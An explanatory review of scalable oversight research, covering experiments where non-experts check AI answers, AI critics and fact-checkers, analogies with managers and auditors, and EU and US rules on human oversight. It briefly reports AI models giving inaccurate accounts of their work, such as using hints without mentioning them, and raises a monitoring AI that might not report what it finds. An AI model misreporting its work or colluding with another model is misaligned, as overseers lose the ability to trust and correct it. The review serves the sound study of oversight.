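Outcomes can also be noisy. Most minor illnesses clear up whatever the doctor does. Suppose 95% of patients recover after a correct diagnosis and 90% after a wrong one. A patient who was 90% sure of an AI's diagnosis and then recovers should now be 90.5% sure. A clinic that compared an AI that was right 90% of the time with one that was right 70% of the time would see recovery rates of 94.5% and 93.5%. It would need nearly 9,000 patients for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would also need a statistician to make sure that the two groups were equally ill to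 begin with.

When an outcome is slow to appear, experts choose an early sign to measure. A doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent strokes checks the patient's blood pressure after a few weeks. The patient can take the same measurement at home with a $40 monitor and no medical knowledge. An expert can often help non-expert overseers most by choosing a test once that they can use on thousands of cases. The refund test and the web address are other examples.

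Experts can also choose the wrong thing to test. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Anyone with a heart monitor could confirm that the drugs made heartbeats more regular. In 1991, Debra Echt and colleagues reported a randomised trial of two of the drugs, in which 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

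## AI assistants for the overseer

An overseer who has no expert to choose the right test can ask an AI to suggest a test. Suppose an AI has told a landlord that a tenant must give 30 days' notice. The same AI or a different one could help the landlord check this in several ways.

| Form of help | What the landlord gets |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Replies to questions such as "Which law says so?" |
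| Critique | An objection, for example that the answer overlooks a clause in the lease |
| Candidate answers | "30 days" and "60 days", with a short reason for each |
| Retrieved evidence | The relevant passages of the law and the lease, with no verdict |
| Task splitting | Smaller questions, such as which state's law applies |

The landlord can read the retrieved passages, but has to take the assistant's word for much of the rest.

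### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to test such help. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without using anything experts have said or written, and the experts then grade the result. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and nonsense. A method that works well enough in such experiments might also work where no expert can grade the result.

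In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with answer keys in place of experts. Participants could chat with an Anthropic model while they answered 100 multiple-choice questions. One group had exam questions on subjects from school to professional level. The other had questions about 5,000-word stories, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story.

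| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points above the baseline of deferring to it. Some asked for individual facts before asking the whole question. Others restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately, or asked for a quotation from the story and then looked it up.

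The results come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues dropped the top scorer in each group for outperforming the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which techniques worked in a way that real overseers rarely can.

### Answering when you know

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias*. Participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But Recchia's team suggests that part of participants' success came from the simple strategy of giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

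A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Someone who scores 57.2% on questions with four options, and guesses when they don't know, knows about 43% of the answers. The model was also right 57.2% of the time when asked directly. If the person gives the answers they know and copies the model's for the rest, their accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

Participants scored 75.4%, which they could have done without recognising any of the model's mistakes. The calculation is a little generous, because the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. For the story questions it gives 72%, below the participants' 76.8%. On those questions they could check the model's quotations against the text, which seems to have helped.

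The strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a person is right on 90% of the questions they feel sure about, and a newer model is right on 95% of the same questions. The person would then do better to accept the model's answer even when they feel sure.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

The paper's two experiments covered subjects that few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

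In one experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 and were advised to use the techniques of Bowman's participants. They took about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answers. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

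Each participant had four questions, and the model's initial answer to one of them was wrong. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, a catch rate of 38%. In 20 of the 72, the model simply gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They lost more this way than they gained by correcting wrong answers, because right answers were three times as common.

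Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, and this helped when the model was wrong. Overall, they scored 73% and the other half scored 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the other experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without using AI. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of things to look up. One question asked for the Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the list suggested looking up the words "klaku" and "krixa". These mean "cry" and "scream", so a dictionary settles the question. But experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%.

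After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. A wrong answer often contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may start to trust the conclusion too.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who had seen GPT-4's answer but no list. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may have pulled both good and bad researchers towards the model's 75%, but ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and they were not randomly assigned.

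Both models date from 2023. A current assistant would probably suggest better things to look up, but it would probably also contradict itself less often, and contradictions were one of the main ways participants caught errors.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

The experiments by Shi and colleagues used newer models and far more data, with 416 people making 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. For some items, people judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and for others, whether a model was lying. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

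One group of people had no help. A second group saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short reason. A third group worked through subtasks prepared by Google's Gemini, which filled in the answers where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

The table compares each kind of help with the model that provided it. The last two columns count items per 1,000, and the counts for assisted people are calculated from the published percentages.

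| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the model was wrong | People right, model wrong | People wrong, model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 127 | 155 |
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 71 | 107 |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 132 | 142 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 80 | 69 |

With both kinds of help, as in the earlier results, overall accuracy barely differs but people correct fewer of the model's mistakes. This matters most if an expert settles disagreements between the overseer and the AI. If that expert were always right, Sonnet and unassisted people would reach 78.0% accuracy. Sonnet and people who had seen its candidate answers would reach only about 72%, because those people would disagree with fewer of its mistakes. For Gemini, accuracy would fall from 76.6% to about 71%.

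People also missed more unsafe plans when they had help. In one dataset, they judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly without help, 84.9% when given subtasks, and 81.2% when given candidate answers.

Shi and colleagues do not claim that the assistance caused these differences between conditions. The assistants couldn't search the web, while the models in the comparison could on two of the eight datasets. Results varied widely between datasets. On questions about bias and fairness, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help than without it, but on one set of factual questions it was 26 points lower with candidate answers.

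Offering alternatives did little to help people avoid a wrong answer. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right answer in a dataset about lying, and 16% in one about emotional intelligence. They didn't know which candidate was Sonnet's top one, so the wrong answer seems to have been more convincing on its own. The subtasks often left people with little to do. Gemini filled in 96% of them on questions about cultural knowledge.

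*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) had reported a similar pattern with GPT-5 mini. People saw the model's two most likely answers to questions where it had little confidence. Their accuracy was 17.4 points higher than without help when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues also tried having a model split each question into subtasks. This seemed to help when a question had separate parts, such as several facts to look up, but not when people had to detect deception. The model would split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. On the GPQA science questions, accuracy was 42 points lower with subtasks than without help. But the test used only 122 questions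 from eight sources, so the result for each source depends on few questions.

Splitting a task works better when each part is easy to check and the parts combine in a simple way. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise a book in sections and then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. But an overseer who checks one part at a time can miss faults between parts, such as two contract clauses that are each reasonable but contradict each other.

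### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports more success from giving people less assistance. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. They then let people decide only the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people 71.3%. Accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%, above the deference baseline.

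Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output on the uncertain sentences. Only search results with selected quotations clearly raised accuracy. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

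People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, at 84% to 86%. But when it was wrong, they did worse than people with no help, even though they saw several on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading.

A quotation can be useful even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Recchia's freelancers could also search the whole web for evidence, but they had read the model's answer first. An overseer usually has to read the AI's work before checking it, as Jain's participants did with Gemini's sentences. But the overseer doesn't need to see a second AI's opinion of that work.

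This kind of help works only if the overseer can understand the evidence. A quotation may be enough for a layperson to determine the date of a treaty, but a set of similar tissue samples won't help them much with a diagnosis.

When groups that had the evidence decided the uncertain sentences by majority vote, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%. But people never saw the sentences on which the fact-checker was confident, and those contained about 125 of its 236 errors. The method also needs a model that is more likely to be right when it is more confident. On the deception questions in Xu's experiment, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

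The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing people the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An organisation that tests an assistant on new staff should therefore test it again once they have experience.

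### AI critics

In 2024 OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Critics that report more problems tend to find more real ones, but they also report more that don't exist. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty. One critic flags 60 of the faulty programs and 45 of the sound ones, while another flags 90 faulty programs and 360 sound ones.

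| | Faulty programs found | Sound programs criticised | Share of objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious critic | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Eager critic | 90 | 360 | 20% |

An overseer who cannot judge the objections has to send all of them to an expert, who would review 105 programs for the cautious critic and 450 for the eager one. But if the critic gives an input that should make the program fail with each objection, the overseer can run the program on that input and dismiss the objection if the result is plainly right. The eager critic is then more useful, because its false alarms take little effort to dismiss and it finds 30 more faults. An organisation can therefore make a critic more useful to non-experts by requiring it to supply a test with every objection.

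### Settling the details beforehand

An assistant can also help before the work begins. People often give an AI vague instructions and then can't tell whether the result is what they needed. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system that breaks a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of small decisions. The user chooses or ranks options and can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". The system adjusts later questions to these replies, then writes a detailed specification for the site.

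Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 requests based on real websites. Another AI model simulated a non-expert user who wanted each site. The score was the share of that user's requirements that ended up in the specification.

| Model writing the specification | No conversation | Open-ended conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
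| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is the relative gain from 36% to 55% with Gemini. Compared with no conversation, the gain is 9 points for Gemini and only 2 for Claude. The test with real users had only one participant, a non-expert who worked on ten cases. Scores rose as the participant answered more questions.

Some important decisions need no technical knowledge. Matt Schlicht could have answered "Who should be able to read a user's email address?" before an AI built Moltbook. Answering "I don't know" would also have been useful, because it would have identified a decision that an expert should make.

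But a good specification doesn't guarantee that the finished site follows it, so someone would still have to test the site. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system can build on an early misunderstanding and lead the user steadily towards the wrong result. They advise against using it where safety is critical.

### Replacing the overseer with an AI

Jain's fact-checker was a better judge than the people it assisted, so an organisation might let an AI do all the judging. The organisation could measure how well this works for fact-checking, where careful research can establish the right answer. The case for relying on the AI alone is weaker for work that has no known right answers to check against.

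*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60% of 92 pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The margin of error was about ten points, so Fable 5 may hardly have been better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

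The researchers' preferences are not a perfect standard either. They agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and the test included only pairs on which they had a strong and clear preference. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model did little reasoning and no web searches. More effort might have improved both the people's judgments and the model's.

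The research group Epoch AI has compared models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. When people graded the work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Epoch would have missed most of that difference without human graders who knew the work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a serious problem if an overseer relies on them to judge quality.

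An organisation that appoints an AI judge still needs cases that experts have assessed, so that it can measure how often the judge is wrong. It also needs a judge that makes different mistakes from the AI that did the work. Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The figure was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, but 0.41 between a model and unassisted people. A perfect referee would have been right 74.9% of the time when choosing between the two models' answers, and at least 78% of the time when choosing between either model's answers and those of unassisted people.

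## How managers supervise specialists

Managers often supervise work they could not do. A British survey in 2000 asked about 1,600 workers how true it was that, if they were away, their supervisor could do their job. The average answer was halfway between "not true at all" and "very true" (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, 2017). If managers can supervise specialists without being able to do their work, perhaps people without domain expertise can supervise AI the same way.

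### What a manager can check

Suppose a town manager with no engineering training hires an engineer to design a flood wall.

The manager sets the goal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed Without Being the Smartest Person in the Room* describes managers of skilled teams as moving from defining jobs to establishing missions. But setting a goal takes some knowledge. If the manager asks for protection from a "hundred-year flood", the engineer will design a wall that the river has a 1% chance of topping in any given year, which amounts to a 26% chance of topping it at least once in 30 years. A manager who took the phrase to mean "not in my lifetime" has ordered the wrong wall, even if the engineer builds it perfectly.

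The manager can also ask what the design assumes. It takes no engineering knowledge to ask which rainfall records the engineers used, or to ask a follow-up question if the answer is "the ones up to 1990."

An outsider can see some parts of the process, such as whether anyone took soil samples, whether a second engineer checked the calculations and whether the design is late. A missed deadline gives the manager a place to start asking questions, but it doesn't show what is wrong, and a bad design can still be on time.

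A second engineer might propose a wall 3 metres high when the first proposed 2.1. The manager can't calculate the right height, but can ask both engineers to explain the difference. If the manager learns that only one of them used recent rainfall records, that exposes a mistake that wasn't visible in the drawings or the schedule. If both had used the old records, their designs might have agreed and the manager would have missed the mistake.

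Finally, the manager can ask someone else who has the relevant knowledge. A team's awareness of who knows what is called *transactive memory*. It lets people use knowledge they recognise in others but don't have themselves, according to *Leveraging project team expertise for better project solutions*. For example, a manager who knows that the county employs a hydrologist can ask the hydrologist about a doubt over rainfall.

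### Referred expertise

Supervising specialists seems to be an impossible job for the directors of large scientific projects. In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'* (2007), Collins and Sanders discuss interviews with two directors who had to make technical decisions about sciences in which they had never done research. The scientists who did that research had to accept the decisions. Gary Sanders, a particle physicist, knew the problem well. He managed the design and construction of the Thirty Meter Telescope from 2004 to the start of 2021, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*.

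Collins and Sanders explain the directors' success partly by referred expertise, which is expertise gained in one field and applied to supervising another. The directors also had interactional expertise, or fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. They could take part in technical decisions but could not have made the scientists' contributions.

Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, later divided referred expertise into two skills. The first is applying technical knowledge from one field to another, such as from high-energy physics to a gravitational-wave project. This works only if the manager understands the new field well enough to see where that knowledge fits. The second is judging specialists. Scientists who champion an approach often insist that rival ideas won't work and that their own is simple and ready to use. A manager who has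 heard this in one field knows when to discount it in another, without having to understand the science. Collins and colleagues offer this as an analysis of what managers do, and they did not measure how often a manager discounts a champion who is right.

Asking a good technical question can take years of preparation. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument from 2000 between Harry Collins, a sociologist who had been studying gravitational-wave physicists since the mid-1990s, and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project. They disagreed about whether LIGO understood the noise in its 4-kilometre detectors. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down almost to the required level, and that the extra length would make up the difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors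 would need in order to get enough light. It had not. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement could introduce new noise. "Of course," said Barish, but he considered that a matter of hard work and not a fundamental problem.

Collins had found a real gap in the argument, with help from a disaffected LIGO scientist's objections, but he could not tell how much it mattered. The detectors reached their planned sensitivity in 2005, so Barish's confidence was justified. A manager with Collins's knowledge and the power to stop the project might have delayed it unnecessarily. Collins and his colleagues think that someone who is only fluent in a field often should not have that power.

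Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, argues that they undervalue referred expertise. The reviewer would rather have a gravitational-wave paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who can talk like a specialist, because the physicist has used mathematics, handled instruments and analysed data. Those who appoint managers seem to agree, since Eggleton (2018) notes that the managers of very large science projects generally trained within the discipline and are seldom professional managers with no scientific background. Big science therefore shows what people can supervise from a neighbouring field, but it is much weaker evidence about what laypeople can supervise.

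### Do experts make better leaders?

Evidence from hospitals suggests that a manager's own expertise makes a difference. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, looked up the chief executives of the 100 highest-scoring American hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders and heart treatment. Hospitals run by physicians scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Among the cancer hospitals, the average was 31.6 with a physician in charge and 23.6 without. Hospital size did not explain the difference.

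Selection might explain why physician-led hospitals score higher. Physicians ran only 235 of about 6,500 American hospitals, or less than 4%, but 51 of the top 100 cancer hospitals. Either physicians are extraordinarily good at running hospitals, or prestigious research hospitals prefer and can attract them. Prestige also raises a hospital's score directly, because part of the score comes from a survey of physicians about hospitals' reputations. The scores of the physician-led cancer hospitals were also about four times as spread out as those of the others, so a group of outstanding hospitals may account for much of the gap. Goodall found that the pattern held when she left out hospitals that appeared in more than one specialty, but she says the study does not establish that physicians lead better.

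Later comparisons have the same weakness. A 2024 comparison reported by AAOS found that hospital systems led by physicians had an average rank of 85.6, compared with 108.0 for the rest. The American Association for Physician Leadership cites work by Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, who found that hospitals did better when more of their managers had clinical degrees. A hospital might therefore get some of the benefit by putting clinicians in middle management.

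Studies that follow organisations over time are more persuasive. In 2009 Goodall reported that the research quality of British universities tended to improve after they appointed an accomplished scholar as leader. In 2011 she, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald used results from 15,000 professional basketball games to show that former star players made the best coaches. The expertise came long before the victories, so winning can't have caused it. But a university or team that is about to improve may find it easier to hire a top scholar or former star player.

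Artz and colleagues studied individual supervisors rather than chief executives. In the British survey, they compared workers' job satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, with two of the workers' opinions about their supervisor. The table shows the difference in satisfaction, calculated from the published estimates, between workers who gave the lowest of four possible answers and those who gave the highest.

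| | Each opinion considered alone | Both considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor could do my job | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Supervisor knows their own job well | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

A supervisor's ability to do the worker's job mattered much less once the analysis accounted for how well the supervisor did their own job. Supervising seems to be a separate skill that people can have without being able to do their staff's work.

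Workers who like their jobs may rate their bosses as more competent for that reason. To test this, Artz and colleagues followed American workers who stayed in the same job at the same workplace. When a worker's rating of the supervisor's competence rose by one step out of four, their job satisfaction rose by 0.12 points on a four-point scale. Following the same workers rules out differences between cheerful and gloomy people as the explanation, but a quarrel with the supervisor could still lower both ratings at once. Mood is less likely to affect answers to a more factual question, whether the supervisor had worked their way up in the company or had started or owned it. On that question, the difference in satisfaction was only 0.05 points, about 7% of a standard deviation.

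None of this research counted the errors that leaders caught. Some of the benefit of expert leaders probably comes from their effect on staff. Goodall suggests that physicians who lead hospitals have more credibility with medical staff, act as role models and help with recruitment. An AI doesn't need a role model, so expertise may help less in overseeing AI than in managing people. It could also help more, if human specialists catch most of their own mistakes before a manager sees them.

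### How auditors use valuers

Auditors have formal rules for relying on work they cannot redo. An auditor of a property company must decide whether its buildings are worth what the accounts claim, and few auditors are trained valuers. The international standard for this situation, ISA 620, lets auditors use an outside expert but tells them how to do it. The auditor has to

- check that the expert is competent and objective,
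- learn enough about the field to define the task and evaluate the result,
- agree with the expert on who will do what,
- examine the important data, assumptions and methods, and
- compare the conclusions with the other evidence from the audit.

If the valuer's work looks inadequate, the auditor must ask the valuer to do more or take further steps, which can include hiring another expert. The auditor alone remains responsible for the opinion on the accounts.

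Suppose an office building earns £2 million a year in rent, and the valuer assumes that buyers would want an annual return of 5%. The valuation is £2 million ÷ 0.05, or £40 million. The auditor can check the rent against the leases and bank statements, and can redo the division. The 5% is the hardest number for the auditor to judge. The auditor can look at recent sales of similar buildings, but deciding which buildings are similar is part of a valuer's expertise. If buyers would really want 6%, the building is worth only £33.3 million, a sixth less.

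The procedure also makes it tempting to check the parts of an estimate and neglect the whole. Emily Griffith, Jacqueline Hammersley and Kathryn Kadous interviewed experienced auditors about complex estimates for a 2015 study and found that auditors tended to verify pieces of management's estimate one by one, but did too little to check whether the whole estimate made sense.

Auditing has inspectors who recheck the work, which most oversight of AI lacks. In 2024, inspectors from the American regulator, the PCAOB, found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 39% of the audits examined. The regulator picks many audits because they look risky, and the figure covers every kind of shortcoming, so it is not an error rate for valuations. Still, without these inspections, the regulator would not know that trained professionals often fail to follow the detailed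 rules they are given.

### Where an AI differs from a specialist

An overseer could use much of the auditor's procedure on an AI's work. They can check the source data, ask which assumptions the result depends on and compare the result with other evidence, whether a person or an AI did the work. A manager's other methods rely more on the specialist being human.

An engineer who hides a mistake risks losing their career and licence, and perhaps being sued, but an AI faces none of these penalties. Its developer may have to pay for its failures, but only for those that somebody notices, as with other credence goods.

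Managers also learn about bad work from the specialist's colleagues. Collins and colleagues point out that whistle-blowers need no technical understanding to report that someone has broken the rules of honest research. An AI working alone has no colleagues to report it. An organisation can assign a second AI to watch the first, but it then has to check whether the second reports what it finds.

Referred expertise may transfer badly too. Collins and colleagues describe the skill of judging specialists as understanding scientists as people rather than understanding their science. A manager who has learned to discount an advocate's enthusiasm can't use that skill on an AI that defends every answer in the same even tone. Managers who have worked with the same engineer for ten years know how that engineer sounds when unsure. They could also learn how AI systems tend to go wrong, but might have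 to learn it again with each new model.

An AI's explanations are also less dependable than a human specialist's. A manager can ask an engineer how a design came about and check the answer against drafts, emails and other people's memories. An AI can give an inaccurate account of how it did its work, as in the experiment where models used hints without mentioning them. A separately recorded log is better evidence if the overseer can interpret it.

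An AI's speed makes it hard to supervise closely. Suppose a manager spends an hour supervising each specialist's 40-hour week. If an AI does the same amount of work in one hour, supervising it as closely would take an hour for every hour it runs, and the manager would have time for nothing else. The manager also can't judge an AI's work by whether it meets deadlines, because it may deliver a bad design as promptly as a good one. And the same AI may produce a flood wall design, a pension forecast and an employment contract in one afternoon, while a manager's experience usually covers only a few fields.

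AI offers managers some new options. They can have ten copies of a system do the same task independently and compare the results, though the copies may share the same mistakes. They can also plant errors to see how the system handles them, or rerun a piece of work with one assumption changed. Human specialists would soon resent this treatment and charge for the extra hours.

AI may also make managers less likely to consult others. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the ability to oversee AI depends on relationships with colleagues and developers, and that convincing AI output may discourage professionals from seeking a colleague's advice. If so, overseers would ask fewer people for help while having more work they couldn't judge alone.

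### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 14 applies to the companies that provide such systems. They must design them so that overseers can, as appropriate,

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
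- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard or reverse the output, and
- stop the system.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each had the 30% catch rate of the overseer in the first section, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 51% of the false matches.

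These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed areas, including recruitment and education. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the new regulation did not change the oversight requirements for the eight listed areas. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only gained time.

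The Act does not define "competence". Its preamble mentions "an adequate level of AI literacy", which someone could have without knowing anything about medicine or hiring. Banks reads Article 14 as expecting overseers to understand both the system and the practical details of their field. A company that preferred to require only AI literacy could appoint a much cheaper overseer.

Even an overseer who knows the field may lack information about the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring software that relies on another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The software's maker may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer, and then can't pass them on to the recruiter. Without those details, the recruiter, who makes the final decision,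 may struggle to oversee the system.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let them "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. It also does not cover software that advises patients, even if they are able to review its recommendations.

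The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises developers of software that helps doctors make decisions to explain the software's logic, data and testing in plain language. The agency's guidance does not exempt software for urgent decisions from the device rules, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the recommendation. In January 2026 the agency said it would no longer enforce those rules for software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is convenient but gives the doctor no alternatives to compare.

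The FDA's test depends on whether a professional *can* review the basis of a recommendation, and a clear explanation may satisfy it without helping anyone catch errors. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the medically trained participants could read the AI's analysis but still fell short of the deference baseline.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how companies should ensure an overseer's competence or how anyone will enforce the requirement. The complaint about enforcement goes a little too far, because the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for organisations that breach Article 26. The complaint about competence is fair, because although Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare its accuracy, no article requires anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the overseer catches.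 A company could therefore comply by documenting a training course.

Ben Green made a broader version of this criticism in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He proposed instead that agencies be required, before adopting an algorithm, to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works.

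## Which partial expertise catches AI errors

The AI Act does not define "competence", so whoever appoints an overseer has to decide what that person needs to know. Many candidates without full domain expertise know something useful. A pharmacist who checks an AI's treatment plan might notice a dangerous dose, and the patient's daughter might notice that the plan includes a drug her father has stopped taking.

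In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans distinguished several levels of knowledge about a technical field:

- **Beer-mat knowledge** is a fact that someone can repeat but can't use, such as that gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime.
- **Popular understanding** comes from magazines and documentaries.
- **Primary source knowledge** comes from reading the field's own papers.
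- **Interactional expertise** comes from long conversation with specialists.
- **Contributory expertise** is the ability to do the work.

Talking with specialists teaches people things that reading does not, such as which papers specialists have stopped taking seriously. Collins's example is a 1996 journal paper by the physicist Joseph Weber that specialists ignored. If an AI cited such a paper to support a claim, someone who knew the field only from its publications could easily accept the claim.

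### Passing as an expert

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with an imitation game. A judge from some group questions two people in writing, one a member of the group and the other pretending to be, and tries to tell them apart. Colour-blind people usually passed as people with normal colour vision, probably because they had heard others talk about colour all their lives. People without perfect pitch usually failed to pass as people who have it. Collins and Evans then tested people blind from a very early age, expecting to find the limit of what conversation can teach, and were surprised not to find it.

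Collins took the test himself after spending nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists. Nine of them compared his answers to seven questions with a real physicist's. Seven of the nine could not tell which answers were his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. But the rules banned mathematical questions, and the answers were edited to remove obvious differences in style.

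Collins passed by giving acceptable answers. These tests didn't ask anyone to find planted errors, so they don't show that he could have recognised a physicist's mistake, as an overseer would need to. Nine physicists couldn't tell from written answers which person had never done their work, so an overseer can't expect an AI's lack of practical experience to show in its writing.

Collins and Evans argue for trusting fluent outsiders on the grounds that peer review and grant committees would be impossible without interactional expertise, and that understanding gained through conversation can be as good as a practitioner's for technical judgements. Collins's own record is mixed. He found the gap in Barry Barish's argument, but when he later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis himself, he got into another heated dispute with the physicists and came to see the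 attempt as futile.

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) compares orthodox and distorted answers from language models to questions about gravitational waves. Some distorted answers accepted that the LIGO detectors had picked up real signals but explained them differently from general relativity. The non-physicists among the researchers acknowledge that they could not have detected the difference without help from physicists.

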